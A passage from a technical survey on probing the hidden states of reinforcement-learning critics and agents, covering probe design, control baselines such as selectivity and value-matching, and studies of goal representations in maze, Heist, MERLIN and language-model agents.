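Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the gem and coin junctions are equally common and have different hidden states, the hidden state gives one bit of information about the object. If the critic gives both junctions the same hidden state, *Z* and *Y* are independent, the fraction is always 1, and the mutual information is zero. Unlike a linear probe's score, mutual information doesn't depend on how simply the hidden state encodes the object, but researchers can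 only estimate it for real networks.

They used four measures. The first two are how much the hidden state reveals about which training level the agent is in and about the discounted reward that followed. The third is how well a pair of consecutive hidden states identifies the action taken between them, and the fourth, already mentioned, is how well a pair can be recognised as consecutive. The table gives the changes for PPO when the actor and critic no longer share layers.

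| Information about | Separate actor, compared with shared trunk | Separate critic, compared with shared trunk |
|---|---|---|
| the training level | −20% | +35% |
| the value | +37% | +41% |
| the action between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's column agrees with Raileanu and Fergus, since a network trained only to predict values holds more information about the individual level. Garcin and colleagues explain the last row by noting that each value equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so hidden states that encode values also carry information about which state is likely to follow. In the assembly-line example, the critic's hidden state changes from "three parts left" to "two parts left", while the actor switches between its two hidden states in no fixed order.

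The actor holds more value information when it is separate from the critic, even though nothing trains it to predict values, because its observations become more informative about value. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's hidden states retained about 89% of the value information available in the observations with shared layers and 90% with separate ones, so the actor had not become better at extracting it. The critic's estimates help decide which actions the policy learns, so a separate critic can lead the agent to collect different experience. Comparing probes between two agents therefore requires an input baseline for each, because a higher score may come from what the agent observes.

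By the same measure, the separate PPO critic retained about 94% of the available information about value, 88% of the information about the level and 86% of the information about the action. The separate actor retained only 52% of the information about the level. These figures may be somewhat too high, since the estimator sometimes underestimates how much information an image contains. Even so, they make it unlikely that the critic discarded everything except the value. They don't show how much of the other information is unnecessary for predicting value, because the level's identity helps to predict the value and an action can change the value.

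Additional training objectives also affect what the critic retains. When Garcin and colleagues also trained the critic to predict how the environment changes, the share of action information rose from 86% to 99%, and the share of level information fell from 88% to 77%. A probe result from such a critic is therefore weak evidence of what value prediction alone would have preserved.

The four measures show that a separate critic's hidden states contain a good deal of information about the level and about what comes next. None of them concerns an outcome, such as which object the agent will collect, so a direct test is needed to find out whether the hidden states contain that information too.

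### Critics that output more than an average

The argument for compression changes if the critic has to output more than one number. Suppose a board game scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One position is a certain draw, and another has an even chance of a win or a loss. Both have an average result of 0, so an ordinary critic can merge them without increasing its squared error.

A critic that outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss predicts less accurately if it gives the two positions the same hidden state. The correct probabilities are 0%, 100% and 0% for the first position and 50%, 0% and 50% for the second. If the hidden states are the same and the positions are equally common, the critic's best answer is 25%, 50% and 25%. This raises the average cross-entropy, the usual training loss for such outputs, from 0.35 to 1.04. Training therefore pushes the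 critic to give the two positions different hidden states. The critic outputs the expected result of the game, so no probe is needed to find it. A probe is still useful for distinctions within a result, such as whether a win will come from a direct attack or from an extra piece.

Distributional critics apply the same idea to returns in general by predicting how likely each return is. They distinguish a guaranteed return of 0.45 from an even chance of 0.9 or 0. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a corresponding compression, which merges two state-action pairs only if their returns have the same distribution. In practice, the method sorts returns into a limited number of ranges, and fewer ranges allow more merging.

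Even a perfect distributional critic would not need to distinguish the gem from the coin at the junction. Three steps to a gem worth 1 and two steps to a coin worth 0.9 both always give a return of exactly 0.729, so their return distributions are identical. The draw example works because the possible results have different scores. When different events lead to the same return, training a critic to predict the return distribution adds no pressure to encode which event will occur.

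Some critics output a value for each action, one of the forms that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists. In the maze with only the gem, a step to the left is worth 0.729 and a step to the right 0.590, because the agent would have to come back. In the maze with only the coin, these values are reversed. The critic now has to distinguish the two junctions, but it only needs to encode the direction of the object, not which object it is. If the coin lay two steps to the left, both of its action values would be the same as the gem's. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that merging states that have matching optimal values for each action doesn't reduce an agent's reward, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish the coin from the gem in that case to choose well either.

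*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of such ways of merging states. The coarsest groups states by their best action. The finest, called bisimulation, merges two states only if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. Bisimulation separates the gem from the coin, since the gem brings a reward of 1 after three steps and the coin brings 0.9 after two. But if a ruby worth 1 replaced the gem, even bisimulation would treat the two mazes as the same. A critic whose hidden states differ between the ruby and the gem therefore encodes a distinction that doesn't affect any reward.

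## Fitting a probe and judging its score

Training doesn't require a critic to distinguish a ruby from another gem worth the same, but a probe on its hidden states may still separate them. Researchers can't tell why from the score alone. The critic may have learned the distinction, or the probe may be using the colours in the image, inferring the gem from the value, or computing the answer itself. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to collect and split the data carefully and compare the probe's score with several other scores.

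### From a frozen agent to a test score

The researcher freezes the agent's weights, lets it act, and records the activations and a label at every step. An agent that keeps to a few familiar states gives the probe little to tell apart, which can flatter the score. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured this effect. The agents steered a small machine through hidden states by choosing some of its input symbols, and a probe had to name the machine's current state from the policy network's activations. The score was the share of the possible improvement over always naming the most common state:

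$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}}$$

The earlier gem probe was 85% accurate, but always answering "coin" is 80% accurate, so the probe's recovery is only 0.25. For one machine with five states, Allchin found a recovery of 0.48 on the agent's own play and 0.26 on random play. With outcome labels, random play would change the outcomes too, so the equivalent check is to start the agent from unusual states and let it follow its own policy.

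The next step is to divide the data into training and test sets by whole episodes or, better, by whole levels. Neighbouring steps of an episode look almost the same and usually share an outcome, so if step 11 is in the training set and step 12 is in the test set, a probe can score well by recognising the episode. Allchin used 70% of episodes for training and 30% for testing. Bush and colleagues tested on separate levels, with 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing.

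*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The paper removed duplicate positions and then split the data by position rather than by game, so positions from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets. A probe could then score well by recognizing the game. This risk is small for most of the paper's labels, which describe the current board, such as whether a player can capture the queen. It would be serious for a label like "White will win", which has the same value for every position in a game.

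Choosing when to sample a state can also leak information about how the episode ends. To sample a state a quarter of the way through an episode, the researcher has to know the episode's length, which is often associated with failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method for predicting when coding agents will fail. It reports AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is chance. The method scored 0.63 at the quarter mark, but 0.57 at a fixed turn that revealed about as much of the run. Final length alone scored 0.61.

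The researcher then fits a separate probe at each layer, because the outcome may be easiest to read in the middle of the network. *Claim Laundering* (2026), which examines models that have to tell whether an agent's action worked, reports that the best probes for actions on phones were at 55–75% of the network's depth. The best of many layers will look good partly by luck, so the researcher should choose the layer and the probe's settings on a validation set and use the test levels only once.

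### Linear probes and their penalties

McGrath and colleagues fitted probes with a sparsity penalty. For a label that is a number, the probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(w^{\top}h_n+b-y_n\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1+\lambda|b|$$

where $h_n$ is the hidden state of example *n*, $y_n$ is its label, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For yes-or-no labels they passed the weighted sum through the logistic function σ and kept the squared error. The more common logistic probe minimises cross-entropy instead:

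$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad p_n=\sigma(w^{\top}h_n+b)$$

One layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, and each probe had at most 100,000 training positions, so a probe could easily fit noise without a penalty on its weights. The penalty adds λ times each weight's absolute value to the average error, and training minimises the total. With λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005, so it is kept only if it lowers the average error by more than that. Most weights end up at exactly zero. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues penalised the squares of the weights instead, which shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them zero.

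A sparse probe can miss information that is spread over a board. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that activates on the queen's square whenever an opponent can capture the queen. A sparse probe would keep weights only for the squares where this happens often, so it would miss the threat on other squares even though the channel always marks it correctly.

### Whole boards, single squares and small networks

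When the hidden state keeps the layout of the board, the same small probe can read every square. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent has 32 activations for each of 64 squares. A probe that reads one square and chooses among five classes has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and one that also reads the eight neighbours has 1,440. Every board supplies 64 training examples, and what the probe learns on one square applies to the others. It can't find facts that the network stores outside the squares it reads, such as the number of boxes left, and it doesn't work in layers without a grid.

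A probe that reads the whole board can add up evidence from every square, but it has to learn separate weights for each one. A linear probe also can't find the agent's position and then read what the network has stored there, because that requires multiplying activations. Bush and colleagues trained whole-board probes with 10,240 weights to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than the same probes trained on the raw board. The 160-weight probes, which predicted the direction of moves square by square, did far better than their baseline.

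A small neural network can combine activations nonlinearly. For example, two activations might be equal (both 0 or both 1) when the agent will get the gem, and different when it will get the coin. No weighted sum of the two separates these cases, but a network with two hidden units can.

### Why a stronger probe proves less

The critic computes its hidden states from the observation. If a layer still contains the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent, a large enough probe could learn to find the shortest routes and predict where the agent will go. The prediction would be right, but the probe itself would have computed it from those positions. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that, with enough data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about the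 input.

A probe can score well by memorising labels instead of using information encoded in the hidden states. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" measured this problem in ELMo, a language model, with probes that labelled words by part of speech. For comparison, it gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

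| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless one. Penalising the weights or training on fewer examples could also make probes more selective. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably make probes more selective.

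A control task for a maze agent must assign random labels to something that recurs in the test set, such as the squares the agent can stand on, since the same squares appear in new levels. If each level had its own random label instead, no probe could predict the labels of unseen levels, so every probe would pass.

However, a high score on random labels can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on such a task and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that a representation may itself contain the information the control task requires. If a critic's layer encodes the agent's square very clearly, even a linear probe will learn random labels for squares. Selectivity is therefore safest for choosing between probes of the same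 layer.

### What to compare the score with

Each control tests a different explanation of a good score.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Input baseline | Fit the same kind of probe to the raw observation | The outcome was just as easy to read from the observation |
| Untrained network | Fit it to a copy of the network with random weights | The architecture makes the outcome readable without any training |
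| Random labels | Refit it to shuffled labels or a control task | The probe can fit whatever labels it gets |
| Value-only baseline | Predict the outcome from the critic's output | The hidden states only repeat the value |
| Value-matched states | Test among states with the same value | The value explains the successes, even if the average score hides it |

An input baseline can be too easy to beat. When Bush and colleagues enlarged their probes from one square to nine, the F1 for boxes that the agent would later push upwards rose from 0.91 to 0.93 in the second layer, and from 0 to 0.40 on the raw board. They concluded that the agent stores this information on the square itself. But a single square of the raw board contains no information about its surroundings, so beating the one-square baseline proves little. A fair comparison should also include a baseline probe that takes the whole board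 as input.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what chosen simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg tested this on small networks that learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which alone would suggest that the network had got worse. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so *U* went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, and the network still captured about the same share of the available information. An agent's random slips lower the ceiling in the same way. The ceiling is an estimate, and if it is too low, *U* is too high.

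For the untrained control, the researcher should run the untrained copy on the same observations, with the same labels, as the trained critic, because letting an untrained agent play would change the outcomes and therefore the labels. If the network had other training before reinforcement learning, the control should be the network as it was just before reinforcement learning began. Allchin probed a pretrained language model for the state of a seven-state machine before the model had received any reward, and got an accuracy of 0.87, where chance was 0.14.

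When the labels are numbers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles them ten times and reports 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average shuffled error. A distance probe that is off by 1.2 steps on average, and by 3 steps after shuffling, scores 0.6. This control is easy to pass because shuffling breaks every link between hidden state and label, including trivial ones.

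### A strong probe that only repeats the value

An example test set has 200 states from mazes with a gem worth 1 and a coin worth 0.9. The agent goes on to collect the gem in 100 of them and the coin in the other 100. The gem was usually placed nearer than the coin, so the critic's values tend to be higher in states where the agent goes on to collect the gem.

| Critic's value | Gem follows | Coin follows | Probe's correct answers |
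|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.729 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.656 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

The probe is right in 172 states, or 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing. But a rule based only on the value, with "gem" predicted at 0.81 and "coin" otherwise, is right in 170, or 85%. The probe's two extra correct answers are both among the 20 states worth 0.729, where it gets 12 right. Random guessing would do at least that well on those 20 states about a quarter of the time.

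This is clearer when the states are matched by value. With ten gem states and ten coin states at each value, the accuracy of the value-only rule falls to 50%. The probe predicts "gem" for every state at 0.81 and "coin" for every state at 0.656, so it is now right in 32 of 60 states, or 53%. A probe that had learned to detect the object would have kept its score. Before giving up, the researcher should refit the probe on matched states, because relying on the value improved its accuracy on the original training set.

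In practice, states rarely have exactly the same value, so researchers have to group values into narrow bands and check that the value no longer predicts the outcome within a band. Matching states by value also makes distance differ between outcomes. In the running example, a gem three steps away has the same value as a coin two steps away, so a probe could separate them by distance alone. Success on matched states therefore shows that the layer contains some information about the outcome beyond the value, but not what that information is.

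*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to keep all the data. It fits one probe to a baseline *B*, here the value, and another to *B* together with the hidden state *h*, and measures how much *h* reduces the uncertainty about the outcome *Y*:

$$I(h\to Y\mid B)=H(Y\mid B)-H(Y\mid B,h)$$

*H* is the lowest cross-entropy that the chosen kind of probe can reach. Subtracting the scores of separate probes can miss what the hidden state adds to the value. If the value predicts the outcome in one half of the mazes and the hidden state predicts it in the other half, the two probes score the same and the difference is zero, even though a probe given both would do much better than either.

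A stricter random-label control follows the same logic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among hidden states at the same position in a language model's reasoning, because the labels depended on position. A probe that only recognised position would therefore do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. All 50 of the main probes still beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. For a critic, shuffling outcomes among states with the same value would similarly control for a probe that only recognised the value.

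*Claim Laundering* reports a case in which models' hidden states seem to contain more information than their output. On phone tasks, the models' final scores predicted whether an action had worked with an AUROC of only 0.51–0.61, while probes reached 0.77–0.80 and a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.59. The comparison between scores and probes is inexact because the figures for the final scores cover only states that came with a claim about what had happened. In two other environments the probes were perfect, but the text there revealed the outcome.

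### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe for success or failure can score well by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything about the run in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that scores each run with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Its AUROC within either task is 0.5, because every run of the same task gets the same score.

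Large benchmarks make this worse, because nearly all pairs of a failure and a success come from different tasks. If *w* is the share of pairs from the same task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

and in their data *w* was below 0.07%. Pooled AUROC is then almost entirely a measure of telling tasks apart. Testing on unseen tasks doesn't help, since a probe can learn what hard tasks look like in general.

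They also probed the hidden states of two language models acting as coding agents, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. These models choose the actions, so they are actors, not critics. Linear probes read the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. Yet the task's code repository could be predicted from the hidden states, in some cases perfectly, and so could the length of the run, with an R² of up to 0.98. For the first model, three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every stage, but they were also near 0.5 within tasks.

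The value-only baseline partly controls for this problem in a critic, because the value in a win-or-lose game is already an estimate of how hard the position is. Where that estimate is wrong, the probe can still pick up differences in difficulty that the baseline misses. A cleaner test compares successes and failures from the same starting state, which requires some randomness in the policy or the environment.

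### The probe that found the ball

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to use a probe trained without labels to find value in agents that play Pong. They mainly studied an agent with separate actor and critic networks. The probe received each moment of a game twice, once from each player's side. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the two values should add up to zero, and training penalised the probe when its two outputs did not. Another term in the training loss kept the probe from always outputting zero.

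The probe had some success finding value in the critic's late layers. In early layers and in the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on or approaching. These features also satisfy the training rule, because the ball can't be on both players' sides at once, so an output of 1 for one player and −1 for the other always adds up to zero. The rule didn't favor value over the ball's position, which was the more prominent feature. An ordinary supervised probe trained with the critic's outputs as labels did find value in the policy network.

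Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned a true value function. Their result doesn't show this, because a probe can end up tracking which side the ball is on even if the layer also holds other information. The evidence is also weak, because they judged the probes by watching them on recorded games instead of computing scores, and because the critic gave nearly even values until the ball had passed the agent, so the probes had little information about value to find.

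### When a probe fails

A low score means that one kind of probe, with a certain amount of data, did not find the outcome in one layer. The layer may still encode the outcome in a form the probe can't read, or the labels may be too noisy. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites Nadaf (2026), who found cases in language models where a two-layer probe and two other methods all failed to decode an answer, but adding a vector to the activations steered the model's output. This happened in 5 of 72 combinations of model and task, so it seems to be uncommon.

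Some checks make a probe's failure more informative. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave their probe a feature that encoded the outcome, and the probe scored 1.000, which showed that the procedure could find a signal when one was present. They also calculated how weak a signal they could detect. For one model, with 142 usable tasks, they could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53.

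Linear probes had recovered less than half of the available improvement for 106 of 153 machines. Allchin then tried small neural networks as probes, and 103 of those 106 remained below half, so a more complicated code was rarely the reason for the low scores. Allchin also took the kind of network being probed and trained it directly to predict the machine's state. Its accuracy was almost perfect, so it could represent the state, but learning from reward probably had not led it to do so.

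## Goal locations, distances and item counts in maze and collecting agents

Many researchers have decoded goals from agents that move through mazes or collect objects, but few looked at a critic. Some probed layers that feed the actor, some probed layers that the actor and critic share, and some studied models that never learned to predict reward. MERLIN, an agent from 2018, comes closest to a probed critic, because part of the probe's input also feeds a value estimate. Only one study here, from October 2026, examined a critic closely, but it edited the critic's input and did not probe its activations.

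### A goal that the agent has to remember

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, built MERLIN for three-dimensional worlds where most of what matters is out of view. The largest navigation task puts the agent in a new building each episode, with up to seven rooms on a grid 15 units square. The agent has 90 seconds to find a goal worth 10 points. Each time it reaches the goal, the program moves it to a random place and it has to find its way back, so it must remember where the goal is to score well.

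MERLIN has two main parts, a predictor and a policy. The predictor turns each observation and the contents of memory into a state variable *z* of 200 numbers, which it stores for later. Training pushes *z* to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation and predict the return. A small value network takes *z* and the current action probabilities as input. The policy also takes *z* as input, but training the policy doesn't change how the predictor computes *z*. The information *z* contains about the goal therefore comes from learning to predict observations and rewards, not from learning to act.

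The probe, a neural network with 256 hidden units, predicted which grid square held the goal. Its average error was 1.67 units, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. Always guessing the central square would give an average error of about 7.5 units if goals were spread evenly across the grid. The probe became more accurate as the agent repeatedly returned to the goal within an episode.

Wayne and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of MERLIN's image-processing layers and to the internal states of two agents that had learned their memories from reward alone. None of these probes predicted the goal's position as closely. The comparison with the image layers matters most because it shows that the current view wasn't enough and that the position came from memory. But the image layers are an easier baseline to beat than a probe given all the earlier images, which must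 contain the goal's position if the agent has found it.

The result does not show that the critic encodes the goal's position. The probe's input was 1,912 numbers, of which only the 200 in *z* go directly to the value network. The rest were the predictor's recurrent state and the entries it had just retrieved from memory, and the position might be readable only from those.

The missing value-only baseline is less of a problem here, because the value can give a rough idea of how far away the goal is but almost no information about its coordinates. With MERLIN's discount factor of 0.96, a goal worth 10 that is 20 steps away adds about 4.4 to the value, whichever room it is in.

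The value estimate depended on memory. It rose as the agent approached a goal that was still out of sight, and its errors were smaller than those of the two comparison agents. Because each building was new, the agent could predict that it was getting close only from what it had stored earlier in the episode and from general regularities, such as goals being in rooms.

Wayne and colleagues also varied the weight on return prediction relative to reconstruction during training. For six weights between 0.1 and 1,000, they trained a network to predict *z* from the value and measured how much of the variation in *z* it explained. This reverses the value-only baseline by measuring how much of the hidden state merely repeats the value. The network explained more of the variation as the weight increased. At very high weights *z* lost information from the other senses, and at very low weights it became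 insensitive to reward. Performance fell sharply at both extremes. MERLIN may therefore have kept the goal's position in *z* because its predictor also had to reconstruct its observations, which an ordinary critic doesn't do.

A second task comes closer to testing value-matched states. The agent first explores a T-shaped maze with a different object in each arm. After a long detour, it returns to find both arms closed and one of the objects in a glass box. It can open one door, and receives a reward of 10 for finding the matching object or -3 for finding the other. A linear classifier that read only the entries the predictor retrieved from memory predicted the correct arm almost perfectly at the start of this last phase. The reward is the same on either side, so if the arms are equally long, the value doesn't indicate which one is correct. But Wayne and colleagues excluded episodes in which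 the agent failed to reach the goal, so the classifier may have decoded either where the matching object was or where the agent was about to go.

A third task shows why it matters when the activations were recorded. Objects in a room are worth 2 or −1, and their values change from episode to episode, so the agent can't know an object's value before trying it. Three steps before the first try, a linear classifier predicted from *z* whether the reward would be positive with 63% accuracy. Wayne and colleagues attribute the excess over 50% to the agent taking more good objects than bad ones. MERLIN later adds a summary of what happened next to the same memory entry, and classification from this summary was 93% accurate. The 93% reflects a record of a past reward, not an expectation, although the agent can consult the record when it meets the object again.

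### Goals that are already in the observation

If the goal is part of the current observation, a probe that finds it may only show that the network has kept its input. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) studied such a network, which other researchers had trained in 2017 to navigate realistic indoor scenes. It combines the current view and a picture of the target view into 512 activations. Muryy and colleagues read the last layer before the network splits into actor and critic heads, so they examined a trunk shared by both.

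They trained small neural networks to decode the agent's coordinates and viewing direction, but not its distance from the target. They also plotted the hidden states on a two-dimensional map that places similar states close together. The states clustered by target, except that two targets with very similar pictures shared one cluster. Within a cluster, the states separated by viewing direction, and then more gradually by location.

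Hidden states varied much less with physical distance than with the target. In a bathroom scene, the correlation between the distance separating two positions and the distance between their hidden states was only 0.09, and in three other scenes it was between 0.14 and 0.24. Among bathroom pairs with the same target and viewing direction, it was 0.67. A probe for location therefore has to detect position despite much larger differences caused by the target.

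This arrangement is useful to both heads, because changing the target usually changes the best action from a given spot and the value of being there. But the target picture is an input, so even an untrained network might give different activations for different pictures. Muryy and colleagues did not compare the clusters with those of an untrained copy or test whether the value output depended on them. They compared the learned representation with a hand-designed one that uses a different kind of input, and they acknowledge that the two sets of errors can't be compared fairly.

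In the 2023 maze study, Mini and colleagues found the goal by looking at activations instead of training a probe. The policy network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They displayed these channels for mazes with cheese in different places and picked out eleven in which the active spot moved with the cheese. This method gives no accuracy score, but they tested the channels in another way.

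They ran the network on a second maze, copied the eleven channels from that run into a run on the first maze, and checked the most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is the control, and shows that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. Moving the cheese doesn't always call for a different action, so the channels may still have mattered in the 60% of cases where the action stayed the same.

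Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The agent then often headed for the matching part of the maze. They scored such edits by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path, so that length alone doesn't lower a path's score. A two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Averaged over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

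For another edit, Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. All these tests measured actions, so they show that the actor uses the cheese's position, but not whether a critic would.

### Choosing the next of several targets

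In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent must reach up to four targets in a fixed order: a blue key, a green key and a red key, each of which opens a lock, and then a gem. Researchers trained a small convolutional network on Heist with PPO and fitted two linear probes to each layer, one to predict the next target and one to predict the direction in which the agent should move.

| Layer | Next target | Direction |
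|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2nd convolutional | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3rd convolutional | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 4th convolutional | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| 1st fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| 2nd fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| 3rd fully connected | 20.4% | 21.1% |

Probe results in the top and bottom rows are close to chance. The next target is easiest to read in the middle of the network, and the direction is easiest to read slightly later. Both become unreadable at the end, where the network produces its action probabilities and value, as expected if a layer close to the output keeps little information besides these.

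The targets always come in the same order, so a probe can predict the next one from which keys are still on the board, without any information about the agent's plans. This makes the 99.3% score less impressive. A baseline trained on the input alone would show how much of the score comes from the remaining keys.

The more informative experiments removed the locks and put one target in each of the four arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could go to any of them, but it still took the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer sent the agent to the green key in 94% of runs. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%.

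This seems to happen because the network doesn't have separate channels for separate targets. When the experimenters replayed the same walk with a different object at the end of a corridor, the channels' average activations rose and fell in nearly the same way (mean correlation 0.93 in the fourth layer) but at a different level. In ordinary play, strongly negative activations cover the areas the agent still has to visit, and they move towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising all the activations may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. It is less clear why lowering them should favour the red key.

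A more targeted edit set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, and the agent then went to the remaining arm every time. This is stronger evidence than the large offsets because zero is within the normal range for these activations, while some of the offsets may push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

The average activation in such a channel behaves somewhat like a count of the targets left. It probably also tracks the value, because the agent reaches the gem sooner when fewer targets remain. A probe for the number of remaining keys would therefore need to outperform a value-only baseline to show that a critic encodes more than value. These experiments recorded which object the agent went to, but not how its value estimate changed.

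Goals can also be read from a network that never predicts reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of other agents' observations and actions. These agents had to visit coloured locations in a certain order, but the records contained no rewards and no labels for the current subgoal. The models learned to predict the next action and, as a secondary task, the next observation.

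In a grid world, linear probes could read the current subgoal from the residual stream, the activations to which each layer of the model adds its output. The probes gave more weight to the correct subgoal as the model received more evidence of where the agent was going. Their accuracy rose up to the fourth of six layers and stayed high after that. If predicting actions is enough to produce this result, a goal that a probe finds in a trunk shared by the actor and critic may be there entirely because of the actor.

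Kobayashi and colleagues then changed the activations *e* with a learned matrix *U*, using a separate matrix for each subgoal:

$$e\leftarrow e+Ue$$

Switching the matrices on in the right order made the model complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had not encountered in training. This worked best in the middle layers, although the probes could still decode the subgoal from the last layers. One possible reason is that the later layers have already begun to turn the subgoal into a particular action. The matrices were trained with subgoal labels to produce the right behaviour, so their success doesn't prove that they act on the same information that the probes decode.

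### Maps, distances and future positions

A language model acting as an agent also has no critic unless someone adds one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B grids written as text, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. They recorded the residual stream at three layers, both at the end of the prompt and after the model had finished reasoning, and tried to reconstruct the grid from these recordings.

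Each probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square as input, and classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

The gap may have a simpler cause. A linear probe that receives activations *h* and coordinates *x* and *y* gives a square the following score for "goal":

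$$s_{\text{goal}}(x,y)=w^{\top}h+ax+by+c$$

The activations are the same for every square of a grid, so the first term raises or lowers all the scores equally. If *a* is positive and *b* is zero, the rightmost squares always score highest, wherever the goal is. No weights let this probe read out the contents of a particular square, even if the activations encode the map perfectly linearly. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

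The neural-network probe found the approximate positions of the goal and the agent. It identified 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but also marked nearby squares. Its single best prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, possibly because the model no longer needed the whole map.

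Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded grid. On average over grid sizes, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map. They may be right, but the real grid predicted the moves better overall, with 86.9% of them optimal on it. Counting a move as right if it suits any of several likely goal positions raises the score for decoded grids, but it would do so for almost any set of guesses because more moves count as right.

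They also decoded the length of the shortest path to the goal.

| Probe | When | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | before reasoning | 3.40 steps | 0.42 |
| Linear | after reasoning | 3.13 steps | 0.47 |
| Neural network | before reasoning | 3.16 steps | 0.40 |
| Neural network | after reasoning | 2.67 steps | 0.36 |

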